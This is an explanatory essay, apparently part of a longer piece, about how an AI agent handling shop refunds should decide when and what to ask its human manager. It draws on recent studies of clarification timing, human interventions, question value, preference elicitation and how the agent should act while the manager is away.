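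An agent's skill at the tasks did little to predict its score. Some agents noticed the problem too late. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one might cancel first, then find no suitable seat and report that it couldn't continue, leaving the user without a flight. A refund system would make the same kind of mistake if it paid a customer before asking the manager whether to approve the refund.

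When the system asks matters even if nothing is irreversible. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at different points while agents worked. The success rates here come from one set of tasks and show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. When the goal was unclear, the rate was 40% without clarification, 78% if clarification came a tenth of the way through, and 50% if it came 30% of the way through. By 70%, clarification no longer helped. When a data source was missing, late clarification seemed to do harm, as the rate was 33% without it and 25% when it came near the end.

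In a further 300 sessions, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide for themselves when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came about halfway through on average, which is far too late to ask about an unclear goal. Every task lacked some information, so the 52% alone doesn't justify their description of GPT-5.2 as asking too much.

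Coding agents have similar problems. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, tests agents on tasks with gaps and contradictions that they discover only as they work. Some agents were confident and wrong, some recognized that they were unsure but made the mistake anyway, and some asked broad questions that didn't target the gap. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for well-chosen questions improved its questions and its success rate, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task.

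Instructions alone may not be enough to make a model ask good questions at the right time. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to get the missing information. Their solution was also to train the model, with separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking a useful question.

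None of these studies reports results for the flagship models of late 2026. They also mostly test whether an agent notices missing or conflicting information, which is easier to define than whether it knows what a particular person would want.

### When people step in

A record of when someone interrupts an agent is closer to what the refund system needs. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each did 20 web tasks with an agent they could stop or take over from at any time. People stepped in to correct mistakes, to get past pages the agent couldn't operate, and to enforce preferences they hadn't mentioned. Some realized they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one.

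One threshold for asking is unlikely to suit everyone, because people differed in when and how often they intervened. Some hardly ever did, while others intervened often and took turns with the agent. A third group stepped in early and briefly, then handed control back, and a fourth waited until late and finished the task themselves.

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict, before each step, whether the person would intervene.

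| Method | Steps predicted correctly | F1 score for interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always ask | 14.7% | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training | 68.1% | 0.286 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on the recordings | 85.3% | 0.302 |

People usually don't intervene, so a system that never asks has high accuracy. The trained model matches that accuracy and also finds some of the interventions. Its F1 score is only slightly better than that of a system that always asks, and with 251 test steps, about 37 of them interventions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

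In a follow-up, people rated an agent that used these predictions 36.8% higher than the earlier agent. The comparison is weak because only four of the original 20 participants returned and the other 12 were new.

Interventions are also an incomplete guide to when a system should ask, because people can interrupt only when they are watching and notice a problem. One group never intervened, and Guo and colleagues left it out of the training and test data because there was nothing to predict. A refund system trained on a manager who never intervened would learn never to ask her, even if she would have objected to some rulings she never saw.

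## What should the system ask, and how far can the answers be trusted?

A customer wants €40 back for a toaster that he says arrived with a broken lever. He wrote 38 days after delivery, and the manager refuses. From inspecting returned toasters, the shop knows that about 65% of such claims are genuine. As in the earlier example, her refusal could come from how she weighs the two possible errors or from what she believes about fraud. She may be harsh and pay only when a claim is at least 80% likely to be genuine. Or she may consider refusing a genuine claim as bad as paying a false one, but wrongly believe that only about a third of these claims are genuine.

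Her past rulings don't show whether she is harsh or mistaken. The system should keep refusing on her behalf if she is harsh but pay if she is mistaken, so it has to ask her something to find out which.

### Five questions about one toaster

| Type of question | Example | Answer if she is harsh | Answer if she is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Should we refund this toaster? | No | No |
| Choice between two cases | Would you rather refund this toaster, or one whose box the courier reported crushed? | The crushed box | The crushed box |
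| Reason | Why did you refuse? | "I can't risk paying a false claim" | "Most of these late claims are made up" |
| General rule | What should we do with late claims about broken goods? | Refuse without proof | Refuse without proof |
| Correction of a draft | "About 65% of these claims are genuine, so we should pay." What would you change? | The decision | The 65% |

A verdict settles one case and a rule can settle hundreds, but neither shows why she refuses. Her choice between two cases shows that a courier's report matters to her, but this is true under both explanations, so it can't tell them apart. Her stated reason could, if it is accurate. Her correction of the draft can tell them apart only because the draft states the fact it relies on. If the draft just said "pay", she would change it to "refuse" under either explanation.

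Small changes make the other questions more useful. The system can put the fact into the verdict question: "We inspected 100 of these toasters and 65 claims were genuine. Knowing that, would you refund this one?" A harsh manager still refuses, while a mistaken one pays if she believes the figure. The system can also ask her to choose between outcomes instead of customers, either paying all 100 claims, 35 of them false, or refusing them all and turning away 65 honest people. When it asks for a rule, it can include a threshold, such as how likely a claim must be to be genuine before the shop pays. A harsh manager would say 80% and a mistaken one 50%.

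### Which question is worth asking?

The system can choose a question by estimating how much each candidate would reduce its uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum covers the possible explanations and p is the probability of each. With two explanations, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

Suppose the system starts at 50% for each explanation. After hearing the inspection figure, the manager would pay 90% of the time if she is mistaken and 10% of the time if she is harsh. Either answer then makes one explanation 90% likely and lowers the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, a reduction of 0.53 bits. The system could instead ask whether she thinks more than half of these claims are genuine. If her answer points to the right explanation 80% of the time, the reduction is 0.28 bits.

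Reducing uncertainty is useful only if it can change a decision. Suppose a wrong refusal loses €40 under both explanations, while a wrong approval loses €160 if she is harsh and €40 if she is mistaken. Refusing the toaster claim then costs 0.65 × €40 = €26 on average. Approving it costs an average of 0.35 × €160 = €56 if she is harsh and 0.35 × €40 = €14 if she is mistaken, or €35 if the two explanations are equally likely. Since €26 is less than €35, the system should refuse the claim if it doesn't ask.

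If she says she would pay knowing the figure, the expected cost of paying falls to 0.9 × €14 + 0.1 × €56 = €18.20. If she says she wouldn't, the system refuses at a cost of €26. The average is €22.10, so the question saves €3.90.

| Question | Expected reduction in uncertainty | Expected saving on this toaster |
|---|---|---|
| Should we refund this toaster? | 0 bits | €0 |
| Are more than half of these claims genuine? | 0.28 bits | €1.80 |
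| Knowing that 65% are genuine, would you refund it? | 0.53 bits | €3.90 |

If a question costs €2 of her time, only the last is worth asking for this toaster alone. If the claim were 90% likely to be genuine, none would be worth asking. The last question would still tell the system just as much about her, but the system should pay the claim under either explanation.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write the value of a question as

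V(a | h) = E[max E(U(y) | h, a, o)] − max E(U(y) | h)

Here h is what the system already knows, a is the question, o is the answer, and U(y) is how good decision y is for the person. Each maximum is over the possible decisions, and the outer average is over the possible answers. The €3.90 is this difference.

The system's starting beliefs also affect which question looks best. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robots that learn from demonstrations and then ask people to choose between two movements. People teaching a robot to carry coffee might keep it away from the laptop but forget about the person nearby. If the robot relies on what it inferred about that person, it wastes its first questions correcting the error. Merker and colleagues make the robot treat poorly taught features as unknown, so it picks pairs of movements that differ in those features. It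 also tells people what it is unsure about and asks them to focus on it.

In simulation, the corrected starting beliefs did up to 30.8% better than the standard method when there were few questions. In a user study, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and the two together worked better than either alone. If the system could tell clearly from the refund log how the manager treats dates but not how she treats photos, it could show her two late claims that differ only in the photo. But telling her to focus on photos might make her give them more weight than she does at work.

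### Can language models ask good questions?

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept. It asked yes-or-no questions, asked open-ended ones, or made up examples for them to judge. GPT-4 then used the answers to predict each person's decisions on new cases. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing articles. The study had 388 participants in total.

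In six of ten comparisons, asking people questions led to better predictions than having them write a paragraph. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraph every time, though the difference was not always statistically clear, and people generally found answering questions less demanding than writing. For email addresses, predictions based on the paragraph were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in .edu. Similarly, a manager who writes "no refunds after 30 days" may not have considered a kettle that leaks on first use.

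Training can improve the questions a model asks. Pranav M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details, and let a small language model question a simulated user who knew them all. They rewarded the model for the share of hidden details it recovered. With the same number of questions, the trained model recovered 78% of them, compared with 28% for the original model. Training made almost no difference when no questions were allowed, so the improvement came from asking better questions.

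Seventy-six people then used both models to recreate photographs. They answered 2.81 questions per picture with the trained model, compared with 4.90 with the other, and the results were closer to the originals. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, but each picture still took less time. People could answer up to 15 questions but typically stopped after three, so a system should ask its most valuable questions first.

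The participants could look at the photograph whenever they needed an answer, but a manager who has never thought about repairs has nothing similar to consult. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Counting each person's response to each feature as one case, participants could then state a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for examples and 75% of the cases where they asked for an explanation.

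Saracay and colleagues also built a shopping test with simulated customers who need the same kind of help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all of a customer's preferences from the start, but only 27.6% of the time after a five-turn conversation. In conversation, none of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any product category. A refund system would probably learn more from showing the manager two repaired grinders and their costs than from asking how she feels about repairs. But the sweater study counted any stated preference as a success, so it doesn't show whether people would give the same answer a week later.

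### Asking once for a rule

If the manager could write good rules in advance, the system would rarely need to interrupt her. Yan's August 2026 study, described earlier, compared three groups among its 113 participants. One group approved every action. For another, a language model let some actions through and passed the rest to the person. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

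| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Although there were fewer prompts, the rules didn't reliably save time. The difference in protection between rules and automated review was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group later, but the results were similar without them.

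Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the rules settled nothing in advance. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, people had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and "allow" rules had let through only 15. The broad categories partly explain why so few people chose "never", since "never delete anything" would also have stopped deletions they wanted. But both actions that read private information were unrequested, so "never" would have blocked nothing they had requested there, and still only 10 of the 35 chose it, because they wrote the rules without knowing which cases would come up.

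This is a good reason not to ask the manager for a complete refund policy on the first day. Yan suggests that a system should look for patterns in repeated answers and propose narrower rules for the person to confirm. For example, after the manager has refunded eight late claims that included a courier's damage report, the system could propose refunding such claims automatically and show her which past rulings the rule would have changed.

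### Is an answer better evidence than a choice?

People often form a preference while answering a question, and the way we ask affects the result, so the manager's answers may not be a better guide to what she really wants than the log. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes a study of two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% picked that program. Others saw the same programs with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives.

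Higher stakes don't necessarily make people's answers consistent. In a Las Vegas casino, people chose between a bet that would probably win a little and one that might win a lot. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87% set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Economists who suspected a flaw in such experiments tried larger payoffs and stronger incentives, but these reversals persisted. They disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

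The manager might similarly favor one customer when choosing between two claims but grant the other more money when setting amounts. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews cases in which people rank options differently when they judge each one alone instead of side by side. Refund requests usually arrive one at a time, so a side-by-side choice may not predict her ordinary rulings.

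Her reasons may be even less reliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and their explanations were as long as those for real choices. These people were judging unfamiliar text, so the manager might do better with her own rulings. Still, she could sincerely attribute a refusal to fraud when the queue had more to do with it, and the system would wrongly conclude that she is mistaken about fraud.

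Recommendations also affect answers, as the experiment with GPT-4's suggested labels showed. Asking people questions first can make them more likely to accept a faulty recommendation. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people an assistant's advice on everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Two of every three responses broke one of the stated requirements. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. They spent 55 seconds reading each response and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, while the others spent 81 seconds and accepted 39%.

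The questions also made the advice fit people's tastes better, which may explain some of the difference. But people who had answered questions accepted 60% of the faulty responses when the error was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. If the refund system asks the manager about photos and then drafts a ruling, she may check its treatment of photos less carefully. The system should get her ruling before showing its own, and keep sessions short to limit approval fatigue.

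What people say in advance can also differ from what they do. In Yan's study, participants said before the task that the assistant should never take certain actions. When it later asked permission for those actions, they approved 24 of 56. They may have found a good reason in that case, or they may have been careless. We can't tell which from the study, so we can't assume that either the earlier answer or the later approval was what they really wanted.

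An answer the manager forms by thinking carefully may still be what she endorses, even if she had no preference before the question. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who ask about values should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". If nobody has asked the manager how to treat travellers, and she weighs the arguments and settles on a rule, she may have had no earlier preference that it could misrepresent. I think that for a new product, such a rule is the best evidence the shop could have.

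The manager's answer is useful only if it reflects a genuine preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists signs of one: it stays stable over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person does and fits their related attitudes. The shop could ask the manager about the 100 toaster claims twice, a week apart, mentioning the 35 false claims first one time and the 65 honest customers first the other. If she says to refuse the claims the first time and to pay them the second, the system shouldn't build a rule on either answer. It should also let her say "I don't know", because people who have no opinion often give one anyway when a survey doesn't offer that option.

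### When an answer contradicts the log

Suppose the manager says that goods that arrived broken should get a refund, late or not, but she refused 60% of such requests in the log. The system shouldn't choose between her new rule and her past decisions without asking her. It can show her a few of those refusals and some approvals next to the rule, and ask which should stand.

| Her reply | What the system does |
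|---|---|
| The rule stands, and the refusals were mistakes | Follows the rule and stops training on those refusals |
| The refusals stand | Drops the rule or narrows it |
| Both stand, because those customers had claimed many times before | Adds an exception for frequent claimants |
| She has changed her mind | Follows the rule from now on and marks the refusals as out of date |
| She isn't sure | Keeps asking her about these requests |

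The system should save her reply with the date and her reason. The reason may be incomplete, but she can check it when a similar conflict comes up. If she made an exception for frequent claimants and later refuses a first-time customer, the system can ask about that difference instead of starting again.

The cases must also be decisions the manager made herself. Wu cites experiments in which researchers secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, which shifted those people's voting intentions. If the system shows the manager a refusal that the copy made and calls it hers, she may defend it and come to believe in it.

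### When the manager can't be reached

The manager is on holiday for ten days when a customer asks for a €180 refund on a grinder. The copy is 80% sure that she would approve it, and a wrong refund would cost the shop €180, so paying now has an expected loss of €36. If making the customer wait for her return loses €15 worth of goodwill, waiting is better. Waiting would be a bad choice if the customer needed an answer about a blender that might injure someone.

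Often the system can take a step that is easy to undo. For €8, it could send the customer a prepaid label and ask for the grinder back, which leaves every ruling open to the manager and gives her better evidence when she returns. Store credit is a less cautious compromise than it looks, because the shop can't take it back once the customer has spent it. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the person can cancel. That helps only if the manager is there to see it, and the system shouldn't treat her silence as approval.

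If the case can't wait and every option is hard to undo, the system should pass it to someone with the authority to decide, such as the shop's owner. It can also share its prediction of what the manager would do, ideally after the owner has formed a view. The log should record the ruling as the owner's. Before the manager leaves, the shop can ask her who should decide in her absence and which payments can wait.
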